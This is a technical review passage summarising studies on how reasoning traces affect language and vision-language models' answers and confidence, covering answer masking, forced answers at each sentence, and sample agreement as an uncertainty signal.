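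Yaldiz and colleagues argue that extraction is a property of the task, whichever model performs it. The results of Li and colleagues suggest something narrower, since the same model, given the same trace and evidence, often rejects the trace's answer when the prompt is arranged differently. Telling the model to check the trace did not have this effect. Qwen3-14B, answering directly after its trace, followed it in 73.6% of cases when told to verify it against the paragraphs and in 72.2% without that instruction. When it reasoned afresh, with the old trace supplied as notes that might be wrong, it followed the paragraphs in 86.6% of cases.

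### Which part of the trace the answer comes from

A trace usually contains both working and a stated conclusion, and the swap replaces both at once. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, separated them by combining right or wrong working with a right or wrong final line on GSM8K problems. Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly 95% of the time when the working was wrong and the final line was right, but only 40% of the time when the working was right and the final line was wrong. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 98.7% and 35.3%. Li and colleagues also found that most of a trace's benefit came from its final line. Keeping only that line left the accuracy of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B within two points of their accuracy with the full trace.

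Welch and colleagues report that a trace can also raise the answer's probability by converging on its meaning without stating it word for word. The intermediate steps can matter too. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) measured confidence in the answer after corrupting a reasoning step in three models with 6.7 to 9 billion parameters. Confidence clearly fell in seven of nine combinations of model and task. It rose for Gemma-2-9B on PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems, and showed no clear change for Llama-3.1-8B on a bracket-matching task. One would expect confidence to fall after a bad step if the answer token depended on more than the last line of reasoning.

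Larger models may be better at detecting when the last line contradicts the working. In Garcia's tests with correct working and a wrong final line, Qwen2.5-7B gave the wrong answer every time. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, did so 30% of the time, and Qwen2.5-32B did so 1% of the time. The 7B model was given a more strongly worded ending than the two larger ones, so the comparison isn't clean. Most of the solutions also came from the benchmark rather than the models. Still, it makes sense that Qwen2.5-32B rarely followed the wrong line while Qwen3-32B mostly followed outdated traces. Garcia's wrong line contradicts the arithmetic just above it, whereas an outdated trace is consistent throughout and only the paragraphs contradict it.

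Size doesn't reliably protect a model either. *Process or Result?* (2025) changed digits in the final result of a reasoning chain and presented the chain to models as their own earlier thinking. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, leading reasoning models at the time, had difficulty identifying the wrong result. In one case, a single altered digit led a model to write new, illogical calculations. Errors placed early in a trace can also persist. When *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) replaced the correct answer in a model's first reasoning step with a number that was off by 1 or 10 and let the model continue, accuracy dropped substantially.

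### Answers that depart from the trace

The strongest apparent counterexample is QwQ-32B, a Qwen reasoning model. In *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) kept most of each reasoning trace but changed its conclusion, either by stating that another option was correct or by adding a plausible argument for that option. QwQ-32B followed the changed conclusion in only 19.5% of cases on GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions, and 13.4% on factual questions from MMLU. The rates were similar when the traces were the model's own, at 21.5% and 9.1%. A second model, built on the same 32-billion-parameter base but trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1, followed the changed conclusion in 40.8% and 81.8% of cases.

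Some of this resistance came from reasoning that the models added after the trace. In these tests, a model could explain its answer before giving it, and could move away from the trace's conclusion as it did so. On GPQA, a 7B model trained on DeepSeek-R1 traces followed a changed conclusion with no supporting reasoning in 23.1% of cases when it could explain first and in 76.8% when it had to answer immediately. But for QwQ-32B, requiring an immediate answer lowered the rate from 17.3% to 11.7%, and on MMLU the effect varied between models. Immediate answers are closer to the single letter in the swap experiment.

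QwQ-32B may still have taken its answers from the trace. The edited traces kept the original reasoning, which supported the original answer and may have stated it several times, as Kang and colleagues found reasoning models often do. The model could have ignored the unsupported last sentence and taken its answer from the earlier reasoning. In the swap by Yaldiz and colleagues, by contrast, the replacement trace contained no reasoning about the original question. The QwQ-32B results are therefore stronger evidence against the idea that the last sentence always determines the answer than against the idea that the model extracts its answer from the trace.

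Other cases are harder to explain as extraction. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) put Qwen3-32B under adversarial pressure. When the model's answer first changed from right to wrong, its trace was still correct in 50.0% of cases on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, 55.1% on a set of short-answer questions, and 32% on GSM8K. The paper attributes the lower GSM8K figure to the answer being the last step of the calculation. These percentages cover only answers that changed under pressure, so they don't show how often answers and traces disagree in ordinary use.

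An answer can also be right when the trace is useless. In one problem from *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), each bass has 11 of one type of bone, each shark has the same number of another type, and the task is to find how many bones a shark has. A model that the paper labels "swapped" wrote a trace about canned peas and canned broth in which every quantity was zero, and then answered 11. The model can't have extracted 11 from that trace, though one example doesn't show how often this happens.

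## Removing the answer from the reasoning in vision-language models

Welch and colleagues removed only the answer from the model's own trace, whereas Yaldiz and colleagues replaced the whole trace. They then measured how well the probability of that same answer separated right answers from wrong ones. This separation returned almost to its level without reasoning on one dataset, but recovered only a little on another.

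The study covers vision-language models on four datasets. OK-VQA contains open-ended questions that require knowledge from outside the picture. MathVista contains mathematical problems about images, and MMMU-Pro-Vision is the vision-only part of an expert-level benchmark. Oxford-IIIT Pet, where the models identify the breed of a cat or dog, serves as a control because written reasoning should help little with this task.

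### Better accuracy, worse ranking

Welch and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B in three settings: the instruction-tuned model answering immediately, the same model prompted to reason first, and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a reasoning-trained version of the same base model. The table gives accuracy and the PRR of the answer's sequence probability, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

| Dataset | Accuracy: no reasoning | Accuracy: prompted | Accuracy: Thinking | PRR: no reasoning | PRR: prompted | PRR: Thinking |
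|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 63.6% | 70.4% | 80.3% | 0.432 | 0.219 | 0.011 |
| OK-VQA | 55.9% | 52.1% | 56.0% | 0.525 | 0.241 | 0.110 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision | 38.1% | 46.0% | 56.6% | 0.450 | 0.123 | 0.357 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 79.3% | 76.2% | 77.2% | 0.710 | 0.231 | 0.120 |

On MathVista, the Thinking model answers far more questions correctly, but its answer probabilities rank right and wrong answers hardly better than chance. The ranking can worsen even without a gain in accuracy. On Oxford-IIIT Pet, the PRR of the answer probabilities falls by more than half while accuracy drops slightly. Prompted reasoning also lowered this PRR on all four datasets in the three other instruction-tuned models.

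Someone running such a system could easily miss the loss, because the system makes fewer mistakes overall. Welch and colleagues also report AUGRC, the probability that an answer is both accepted and wrong, averaged over every possible acceptance rate. On MathVista it improves from 0.143 without reasoning to 0.104 in the Thinking model. A random ranking would score 0.182 without reasoning and 0.099 in the Thinking model, half the error rate in each case. So the probabilities helped the system avoid mistakes when it didn't reason, but were slightly worse than a random order in the Thinking model.

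In text models, a higher answer probability can even be a sign that the answer is wrong. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on and off, and fitted a weighted sum of six confidence signals to predict correctness. The weight on the answer's log-probability was 0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with it on, so when the model reasoned, a more probable answer was more likely to be wrong, given the other five signals. This reversal didn't occur in Qwen3-32B, where the weight was negative in both modes.

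MMMU-Pro-Vision is an exception, because the Thinking model's answer probabilities kept a PRR of 0.357 there. The model's ECE of 0.433 almost equals its error rate of 43.4%, which suggests an average answer probability of about 0.999. The probabilities were therefore compressed near one but still related to accuracy. On MathVista, the same calculation gives an average of about 0.99, so the probabilities were slightly less compressed, but they hardly separated right answers from wrong ones.

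One explanation for the exception is that on very hard questions, some traces end without settling on an answer, which would give the answer token a lower and informative probability. The results for Monte Carlo sequence entropy, which averages over ten responses, fit this explanation. Its PRR on MMMU-Pro-Vision rose from 0.447 without reasoning to 0.556 in the Thinking model, perhaps because ten responses are more likely to include an unsettled trace. But Welch and colleagues don't test this explanation.

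Rounding may also account for part of the loss on MMMU-Pro-Vision. With prompted reasoning, the PRR was 0.123 for the answer token's probability and 0.376 for the entropy of the same token's distribution. Answers on this dataset are a single token, and when one token has nearly all the probability, the two scores should rank the answers almost identically. But entropy also uses the tiny probabilities of the other tokens, which lose much less precision to rounding. On the other three datasets, entropy ranked answers no better than probability did, so rounding probably doesn't explain the losses there.

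### Implicit answer conditioning

Welch and colleagues attribute the loss to *implicit answer conditioning*, in which the trace makes the answer highly predictable before the model writes it. Images add a difficulty because the picture may still be ambiguous after the trace has stated one reading. If a blurred mark on a ruler could be a 2 or a 3, the model may still write "the length is 3 inches", and the answer token then follows a sentence that omits the model's uncertainty.

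The paper defines the shift in confidence as the probability of the final answer $\hat{y}$ with reasoning minus the probability of that same answer without it:

$$\Delta s = s(\hat{y} \mid x, r) - s(\hat{y} \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the question with its image and $r$ is the trace. Its predicted signature is that the average shift is positive and about equal for right and wrong answers:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta s \mid \hat{y} \text{ right}] \approx \mathbb{E}[\Delta s \mid \hat{y} \text{ wrong}].$$

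Adding 0.2 to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, but rises that vary between questions for reasons unrelated to correctness damage it. Suppose that right answers start at 0.6 and wrong ones at 0.5, and that reasoning adds 0.05 on half the questions and 0.35 on the other half, whether or not the answer is right. The average rise is 0.20 for both right and wrong answers. But a right answer with the small rise ends at 0.65, below the 0.85 of a wrong answer with the large rise, so the AUROC falls from 1 to 0.75.

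To measure the rise, Welch and colleagues cut Qwen3-VL-8B's prompted MathVista traces at each token, inserted the tag that opens the answer, and computed the probability of the answer the model eventually gave. The average shifts for traces that ended in right and wrong answers stayed close throughout. They also compared individual questions with and without reasoning, and found that token-based scores tended to rise whether the answer became right, stayed right, became wrong or stayed wrong.

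Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, gave seven text models, including GPT-4o, more than 15,000 questions from MMLU and asked for either a direct answer or at least three steps of reasoning first. With reasoning, the chosen option's probability rose in all seven models, and it rose more for wrong answers than for right ones. We would expect this near the upper limit, because right answers usually start with higher probabilities, so wrong answers must rise more if all end close to one.

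The two studies also use different baselines, which may explain part of the disagreement. Fu and colleagues compare the probability of whichever option the model chose under each prompt. Welch and colleagues track the probability of the final answer, even when the model would have chosen a different one without reasoning. When reasoning corrects a mistake, the final answer starts with a low probability that then rises sharply. MathVista has many such corrections, and they increase the average rise for right answers. An exactly equal rise for right and wrong answers is therefore not a dependable sign of implicit answer conditioning. The prediction that confidence rises for wrong answers too is more robust, and both studies support it.

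Confidence rises even when reasoning does not change the model's answer. When Fu and colleagues kept only the questions on which a model chose the same option under both prompts, ECE still rose in all seven models. It went from 0.06 to 0.21 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.07 to 0.09 in GPT-4o. Accuracy on these questions is the same under both prompts, so the change must come from the probabilities.

A larger study of vision-language models suggests that the trace often strengthens a preference the model already had. *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues, 2026) tracked answer probabilities step by step in 18 models from the Qwen and InternVL families. When the final answer was wrong, the probability of the chosen option stayed high or rose while that of the correct option fell. Models often favoured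 their final answer before the first reasoning step or within the first few steps. In such cases, the trace can make a wrong answer the model already favoured more probable, removing the uncertainty that would have marked it as risky.

### Trace length, answer mentions and repeated rounds

Welch and colleagues found that the number of reasoning tokens correlated with lower confidence on every score, after controlling for whether the answer was right. If reasoning raised confidence simply by adding text, longer traces would have gone with higher confidence.

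This comparison is between different questions, and harder questions tend to produce both longer traces and more doubt, so it can't show what would happen if a model wrote more about the same question. Within a single trace, confidence in the final answer grows as the text gets longer. The length result shows that more words don't always mean more confidence, but it doesn't show what those words contribute to confidence.

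Welch and colleagues next counted how often the final answer appears in the trace. OK-VQA suits this count because its answers are short words or phrases that a program can find unambiguously. In Qwen3-VL-32B, answers that appeared more often in the trace had higher probabilities, and this was also true among wrong answers alone. The correlation was positive across all datasets and models with prompted reasoning. Agreement across samples and the model's own yes-or-no judgement of its answer were almost uncorrelated with the number of mentions.

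The correlation could also arise because a model that gives an answer a high probability before reasoning both mentions it more often and gives it a higher probability at the end. Restricting the analysis to wrong answers doesn't rule this out, because a model can start with a high probability on a wrong answer.

In another experiment, Qwen3-VL-8B answered each of 200 MathVista problems over several rounds. After each answer, it was prompted to reason further and answer again, with all earlier traces and answers still in context. The answer's log-probability was clearly below zero in the first round but close to zero (a probability close to one) from the second round on. Welch and colleagues report that the model became more likely to repeat its earlier answer but no more accurate.

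They describe this as a toy experiment and an extreme form of the effect. From the second round on, the model can copy its previous answer, whereas a normal response has no earlier round to copy from. The experiment still shows that asking a model to think again in the same conversation and then reading its new answer probability is a poor way to check the first answer.

Confidence can also rise when the reasoning doesn't lead to the answer. In one case from Fu and colleagues, a model had to pick the option that is *not* a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. Its reasoning described all four options as symptoms, including bradycardia (a slow heartbeat). It then chose bradycardia, which was correct, with a probability about 10 percentage points higher than when it answered without reasoning. Reasoning that treats every option alike can't make one of them predictable, so something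 else must have raised the probability.

### Masking the answer on OK-VQA

Masking tests the effect of answer mentions directly. Welch and colleagues used prompted traces from Qwen3-VL-8B on OK-VQA and kept the 3,900 cases in which the predicted answer appears in the trace. Suppose that a picture shows a ladder and a hose, and the question asks which vehicle carries them:

1. The model writes, "These are typical of a firetruck. A firetruck carries both." It answers "firetruck" with high probability.
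2. The researchers replace every exact occurrence of the answer in the trace with a mask, which gives "These are typical of a (masked). A (masked) carries both."
3. They keep "firetruck" as the final answer and recompute its probability after the masked trace.
4. For comparison, they return to the original trace, mask the same number of tokens at random places, and compute the probability again.

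After masking, the answer should remain probable if the picture clearly shows a firetruck, but become less probable if the model had guessed, because the model can no longer copy its earlier guess. The table gives the PRR of three token-based scores. Mean token entropy is the average entropy over the answer's tokens.

| Score | No reasoning | Full trace | Answer masked | Random tokens masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
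| Sequence probability | 0.498 | 0.141 | 0.475 | 0.210 |
| Length-normalised probability | 0.469 | 0.075 | 0.436 | 0.146 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.481 | 0.071 | 0.329 | 0.137 |

For sequence probability, masking the answer recovers 94% of the PRR lost to reasoning, compared with 19% for random masking. Some recovery from random masking is expected, because these traces average only about 49 tokens and a random mask will sometimes cover the answer or a word that reveals it.

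In the earlier comparisons, reasoning also changed the answers. It might have corrected the easy mistakes and left only those that are hard to detect, which would lower the PRR even if the probabilities worked as before. The masking comparison rules out this explanation. The masked and unmasked conditions score exactly the same answers, 57.7% of which are right, so a change in the answers can't explain the difference between 0.141 and 0.475.

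Once the answer is masked in the trace, the model must predict it from the picture, the question and whatever clues remain. The recovered score may therefore be close to the confidence the model would have had without reasoning. Consistent with this, none of the three scores ranks answers better after masking than it did without reasoning. Masking therefore does not show that the rest of the trace contains useful information about correctness.

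Welch and colleagues take the remaining gap, between 0.475 and 0.498, as a sign that implicit answer conditioning goes beyond explicit mentions. The masks remove only exact matches, so a trace about a firetruck could still contain "fire engine". But the gap is weak evidence because it is small, the answers given without reasoning are a different set, with an accuracy of 59.7%, and the masks make the text unnatural. The entropy score supports the claim better, since it recovers only 63% of its loss.

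The masked traces also come from an instruction-tuned model that reasoned briefly on request. On the same dataset, the Thinking model's traces average 295 tokens and yield a lower PRR. The conclusion can appear in more wordings in a longer trace, so masking exact matches might restore less of the ranking for the Thinking model.

### Why the same mask works less well on mathematics

On MathVista, masking the answer raised the PRR of sequence probability from 0.115 to 0.200, still far below the 0.522 that the model reached without reasoning on the same kind of subset. Random masking lowered the PRR to −0.032. Welch and colleagues suggest that masking may disrupt tokens that contribute to the structured reasoning that mathematical solutions need.

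A mask can remove too much. Suppose a problem asks for the area of a rectangle 2 cm wide and 4 cm long, and the model wrongly divides instead of multiplying and answers 2. Masking every "2" in the trace also deletes the width, which the model needs to evaluate any answer. On OK-VQA, the word "firetruck" rarely has a second role like this. Random masks do similar harm by deleting operators and intermediate results. Without these parts of the calculation, the model has little basis for favoring right answers over wrong ones.

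A mask can also remove too little. If the trace contains "4 divided by 2 is (masked)", the model can still work out the missing number and fill it in with high confidence, even if division was the wrong operation. In mathematics, the earlier steps often determine the answer, so one can't remove the answer without removing the reasoning.

The low PRR after masking could therefore mean that implied answers keep the probabilities uninformative, or that damaging the trace has made them uninformative in a new way. Masking the answer still did better than masking random tokens on all three scores, so answer mentions evidently matter on MathVista too, but how much of the loss they cause is unknown.

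### Agreement across samples

Measuring agreement across samples doesn't use the answer token's probability. The table shows the PRR that Welch and colleagues measured for this agreement in Qwen3-VL-8B, with ten responses per question.

| Dataset | No reasoning | Prompted reasoning | Thinking model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 0.345 | 0.684 | 0.767 |
| OK-VQA | 0.436 | 0.478 | 0.502 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision | 0.107 | 0.434 | 0.455 |
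| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 0.525 | 0.264 | 0.223 |

On MathVista, agreement ranked the Thinking model's answers well, while sequence probability was close to random. Both scores come from the same model on the same questions. The differences between traces still contained the information about correctness.

Prompted reasoning also improved the calibration of agreement, lowering its ECE in all sixteen combinations of model and dataset. On Oxford-IIIT Pet, Qwen3-VL-8B's ECE fell from 0.143 to 0.103 even though the PRR halved.

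The drop in PRR on Oxford-IIIT Pet doesn't seem specific to one model. With prompted reasoning, the PRR of agreement fell on this dataset and rose on the other three in all four instruction-tuned models. The evidence for a drop is weaker by Spearman correlation, a second measure of ranking, because it improved on Oxford-IIIT Pet in two of the models.

A likely reason is that mistakes about breeds don't vary much from trace to trace. On a math problem, the model may misread a label in one trace and make an arithmetic error in another, so its wrong answers differ. When it mistakes one breed for a similar one, it may misread the picture the same way every time, so each trace gives the same wrong name.

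Althoubi found that reasoning does make errors more alike in text models. Althoubi drew eight responses per problem from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on five benchmarks, with reasoning on and off, and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the rate was 38% with reasoning off and 51% with it on. It rose in all ten combinations of model and dataset. Reasoning also leaves fewer wrong answers, so the two modes fail on different problems. When Althoubi compared only problems on which both modes made at least two errors, the rate still rose with reasoning in all nine combinations with enough data.

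In that study, agreement separated right from wrong answers slightly better with reasoning off. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, its AUROC was 0.952 without reasoning and 0.918 with it. The large gains on MathVista were measured against a different baseline, so the two results may not conflict. Without reasoning, the image models gave only a short answer. Althoubi's models still wrote responses whose length varied enough to predict correctness, so they probably showed some working even with the reasoning mode off. Most of the benefit may come from sampling different worked solutions, with or without a formal reasoning trace.

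Agreement between sampled answers cannot reveal an error that the model makes every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) isolated questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in its most probable response and in 15 further samples. It tested semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures their spread. The AUROC was between 0.36 and 0.54 on these repeated errors and between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied. The models answered science and trivia questions without long reasoning traces. Larger models did not repeat errors less often, but different models seldom repeated the same ones. Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. A second model can therefore expose mistakes that more samples from the first would not.

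Drawing more samples helps with errors that vary from sample to sample. On MathVista, the ranking by agreement improved steadily as Welch and colleagues drew more responses. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in three text reasoning models on 17 tasks, agreement separated correct from incorrect answers less well than verbalised confidence did, with either a few samples or a moderate number. With just two samples, the two signals combined outperformed either one alone with many more samples.

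## Cutting the trace short to find where the answer settles

Welch and colleagues cut traces at every token to compare how far confidence rose for right and wrong answers. Cutting the trace can also show when a model's answer stops changing. If the answer settles halfway through, the near-one probability at the end comes from something the model wrote much earlier, and later checking didn't lower it.

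In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for this point in three open-weight models: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model. They used problems from MATH-500 and the AIME 2025 competition, ZebraLogic's logic puzzles, and GPQA-Diamond, a selection of the best GPQA questions.

### Forcing an answer after each sentence

The method has five steps:

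1. The model writes a complete trace, and the researchers split it into sentences.
2. They keep the question and the first *i* sentences and delete the rest.
3. They append the marker that ends the model's reasoning, then the words "Therefore, the final answer is" and an opening box.
4. The model fills in the box. This is a *forced answer*, and the researchers record it together with the probability of its first token.
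5. They repeat this for every *i*, from zero (no reasoning) to *n* (the whole trace).

The table shows the method applied to the attempt at the train question that ended in the right answer, B. Its sentences and numbers are invented.

| Cut after | Forced answer | Its probability | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. (no reasoning) | C | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 1. "9:40 to 12:40 is three hours." | C | 0.42 | 0.25 |
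| 2. "12:40 to 13:15 is 25 minutes." | A | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 3. "Wait, 20 minutes to 13:00 and 15 more is 35." | B | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 4. "So the journey takes 3 hours 35 minutes." | B | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 5. "Let me check by counting back from 13:15." | B | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| 6. "That gives 9:40, so the answer is B." | B | 0.999 | 0.999 |

If $p_i$ is the confidence after sentence *i*, that sentence's contribution is $\Delta_i = p_i - p_{i-1}$. Scalena and colleagues call the sentence with the largest contribution the *commitment boundary*. In the last column, the boundary is sentence 3, which raises the probability of B by 0.83.

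The paper defines $p_i$ in two ways. In the main text, it is the probability of the most likely first token, whichever answer that token begins. In an appendix, it is the probability of the first token of the final answer. The two definitions can place the boundary differently when another answer becomes highly probable before the final one does. In the third column of the table, the largest rise comes at sentence 2, where A becomes the most likely answer.

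Different numbers can share a first token, so the researchers dropped every trace in which a forced answer differed from the final answer but began with the same token. This removed about 9% of traces overall, but 57% of Gemma's 90 traces on AIME 2025.

### A jump in the middle of the trace

To compare traces, Scalena and colleagues rescaled confidence so that 0 is the level without reasoning and 1 is the level after the full trace:

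$$\tilde{p}_i = \frac{p_i - p_0}{p_n - p_0}.$$

For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, most confidence values fell near 0 or near 1. Across 3,119 traces from this model, the largest rise from a single sentence was a median of 4.6 times the second largest. After that jump, confidence stayed above the midpoint between the two levels in every trace the study kept, in all three models.

The jump came after 13–23% of the tokens in Gemma and 43–68% in gpt-oss-20b, depending on the dataset. Its position depended more on the model than on the dataset. It also varies between individual traces, so cutting them all at the same fraction works badly. On MATH-500, doing this lowered accuracy from 80% to as little as 57%.

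An answer's probability can jump even when its logit lead grows steadily. Suppose the final answer has one rival and each of three sentences raises its logit lead by 4, from −6 to −2, then 2, then 6. The probabilities are 0.002, 0.12, 0.88 and 0.998. The middle sentence raises the probability by 0.76 and the other two raise it by 0.12 each, so the largest rise is 6.5 times the second largest even though all three sentences add equally to the lead. The study reports only probabilities, so its ratio of 4.6 is good evidence that the final answer takes the lead abruptly, but weaker evidence that one sentence contributes most of the change in logits.

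The jump may also come where the trace states an answer, after the sentence that derives it. In one example from *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), a model has to find the minimum of an expression. After the model wrote out the inequality proving that the expression is at least 16, the answer's probability was still 0.00. It reached 1.00 one sentence later, when the model wrote that the minimum is 16. In another of the paper's examples, the answer had a probability of 0.97 from the first step. The model then worked through ten more steps, correctly calculating the average speeds of five runners, and no step moved the probability by more than 0.03. Both traces ended with a probability close to one, even though the answer became probable after the real work in the first trace and before it in the second.

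Words of doubt don't show whether the answer has settled. Scalena and colleagues found that sentences beginning with words such as "wait" and "but" were about equally common before and after the jump. For Qwen3-14B, roughly 12% of sentences began with "but" both before and after it.

### Intermediate guesses

Before the jump, a model sometimes gives a high probability to an answer it later drops. Scalena and colleagues count a forced answer as an intermediate guess if it differs from the final answer and its probability is above the midpoint between the no-reasoning and full-trace levels. In the train example, the midpoint is 0.70, so A, at 0.80, counts as an intermediate guess, but C, at 0.40, does not.

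In gpt-oss-20b's MATH-500 traces, these guesses had an average probability of 0.69. Traces that contained one averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for traces that went straight to the final answer. On the mathematical benchmarks, gpt-oss-20b assigned low probability to most of its wrong intermediate answers, while Gemma and Qwen3-14B often assigned high probability to theirs.

Independent traces for the same question tend to pass through the same guesses. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, the median overlap between two traces was 0.71, measured as the number of guesses they shared divided by the number that appeared in either. If one wrong value appears in most of the model's traces for a question, the traces that fail to move past it will all end in the same wrong answer. This may partly explain Althoubi's finding that reasoning makes a model's errors more alike.

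An answer's probability partway through a trace doesn't show whether the model will keep that answer. At sentence 2 of the train example, the model gives A a probability of 0.80 but later switches to another answer. Scalena and colleagues know which answers are final because they have the complete trace, and they trained classifiers on the model's activations to distinguish guesses from final answers as the model writes.

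### Altering numbers before and after the jump

If the answer is settled at the jump, damaging the text before it should change the answer more often than damaging the text after it. Scalena and colleagues tested this with gpt-oss-20b on AIME 2025 by adding a random nonzero integer between −5 and 5 to some of the numbers in a trace, then forcing a new answer. The table shows how often the new answer matched the original.

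| Share of numbers altered | Altered before the jump | Altered after the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The two conditions differ in both which numbers were altered and how much of the trace was kept. The researchers deleted everything after the jump when they altered the numbers before it, but kept the whole trace when they altered later numbers. Only in the second condition, then, did the model still have intact text, including the sentences that had already settled the answer. A fairer test would keep the full trace in both conditions. If altering the early numbers then left the answer unchanged, the later restatements would be supporting it too.

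Scalena and colleagues call the text after the jump *epiphenomenal*, concluding that it has little or no influence on the final answer. Their results at 50% don't quite fit this. Altering later numbers changed the answer in 28% of runs, although the decisive sentences were still present and correct. Truncation shows only that a model can do without the later text, which may still influence the answer when it is present. In Garcia's experiments, a wrong final line overrode correct working in most of Qwen3-8B's answers.

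If a trace states its answer five times, the model could copy it from any of the five. Removing the last four statements may leave the answer unchanged, but altering them may still change it. On this reading, the jump marks where the trace becomes sufficient to produce the answer, though the answer token may still depend on later text.

### Traces that the study leaves out

Scalena and colleagues dropped traces where the model was already right without reasoning, and those where the full reasoning raised the correct answer's probability by less than 0.5. Every remaining trace contains a large rise in that probability, which makes a visible jump more likely. This selection also excludes most traces in which the model favours its answer from the start, a pattern Sánchez Villegas and colleagues often saw in vision-language models.

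The second rule also means that almost every trace that passed the filter ended with the correct answer, because a correct answer that gained at least 0.5 in probability must have finished at 0.5 or higher. The study can therefore show how correct answers settle, but it can't compare them with wrong ones.

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forced an answer after every sentence and applied no such filters. Two of their models, Qwen3-14B and gpt-oss-20b, are also in the study by Scalena and colleagues. The table shows how often the forced answer matched the no-reasoning answer throughout the trace, and the average number of changes per trace. The figures in brackets count a change only if the new answer lasted for several sentences.

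| Task | Qwen3-14B: never changed | Qwen3-14B: changes per trace | gpt-oss-20b: never changed | gpt-oss-20b: changes per trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 55.4% | 3.1 (0.6) | 50.3% | 2.9 (0.8) |
| Numeric answers | 18.2% | 8.8 (1.8) | 8.0% | 13.8 (2.7) |
| Choosing a tool | 96.4% | 0.2 (0.0) | 93.0% | 0.3 (0.1) |

On about half of the multiple-choice questions, the model's forced answer never changed. Its probability may still have risen sharply, but the trace only strengthened a choice the model would have made anyway. On mathematical problems, the answer nearly always changed, and it did so many times, not just once. Most of these changes lasted only a sentence or two.

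The unfiltered results do support the broader claim that answers often settle well before the trace ends. Datta and colleagues found that 32–67% of reasoning tokens came after the answer last changed, even on harder benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond and problems from AIME 2026.

### Whether a forced answer is the model's own

At any cut, a model can either answer at once or continue reasoning. If $r_{\le i}$ is the trace so far and $s$ is a possible continuation, the probability of eventually answering $a$ is

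$$\sum_s P(s \mid q, r_{\le i})\, P(a \mid q, r_{\le i}, s).$$

Among traces that share the same beginning, the across-trace probability of an answer can differ from the probability the model gives that answer when the trace is cut there and the model is forced to answer. In the same way, the direct-answer probability can differ from the across-trace probability over all traces.

Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, produced an extreme case of such disagreement. At 90 points in MATH-500 traces where a small reasoning model's forced answer was right, they inserted a sentence claiming that the model had made an error and that the correct answer was a different, wrong value. Answers forced right after this sentence were correct only 32.2% of the time and matched the planted value 64.4% of the time. When the model could continue reasoning, 93.6% of its answers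 were correct, compared with 94.4% without the planted sentence. The forced answer usually followed the most recent statement in the trace, even though further reasoning nearly always led to the correct answer.

Early forced answers also depend on how the request for an answer is worded. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, cut traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B and asked for the answer in two different wordings. A model that had settled on an answer, right or wrong, should have given the same one to both. The two answers differed 54% of the time in the first tenth of a trace and still differed 16% of the time in the final third.

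A model may give the same answer at several cuts in a row without having settled on it. On one MATH-500 problem, the 7B model gave the wrong answer 37 at ten consecutive cuts before reaching the correct answer, 46. Mo and colleagues examined 1,500 traces from this model. In 736 of them, several consecutive forced answers agreed on a value that the model later abandoned, and 84.2% of those 736 traces ended in the right answer. In a separate run, two people labelled all 134 cases in which the forced answers had agreed on a wrong value. They judged that the model had settled on that value in 24.6% of cases and had not yet converged on any answer in 56.7%. They judged the rest to be artefacts of the answer format.

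A forced answer needn't appear anywhere in the trace, and many of the answers that Mo and colleagues saw the model abandon were probably ones it gave only when prompted. This may be why their result seems to contradict Kang and colleagues, who found that reasoning models rarely correct a candidate answer once they have written it down.

Correct forced answers are much more stable. Zhou and colleagues found 379 points at which the forced answer was right and sampled four new continuations from each. Accuracy fell by an average of 3.6 percentage points with continuation, and at 348 of the 379 points all four continuations kept the right answer. Nearly all the answers Scalena and colleagues kept were correct, so the stability they report after the jump may be partly a property of correct answers.

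How a model is prompted for its answer can affect accuracy as much as cutting its reasoning short. *VERS* (2026) tested a model on 387 questions, stopping its reasoning once four forced answers in a row agreed. Returning that answer was 13.7 points less accurate than letting the model continue. Stopping at the same point but letting the model write a normal response lowered accuracy by only 3.9 points. The text up to the cut was identical, so about ten of the 13.7 points came from making the model fill in an answer box immediately.

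The prompt that forces an answer can also help the model reach one. *Reasoning Theater* (2026), which uses forced answers alongside classifiers trained on activations, points out that the model runs a few forward passes between the cut and the answer, and can use them to gather information from the earlier text. A forced answer may therefore depend partly on computation the model had not done before the cut.

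### Answer distributions at each tenth of the trace

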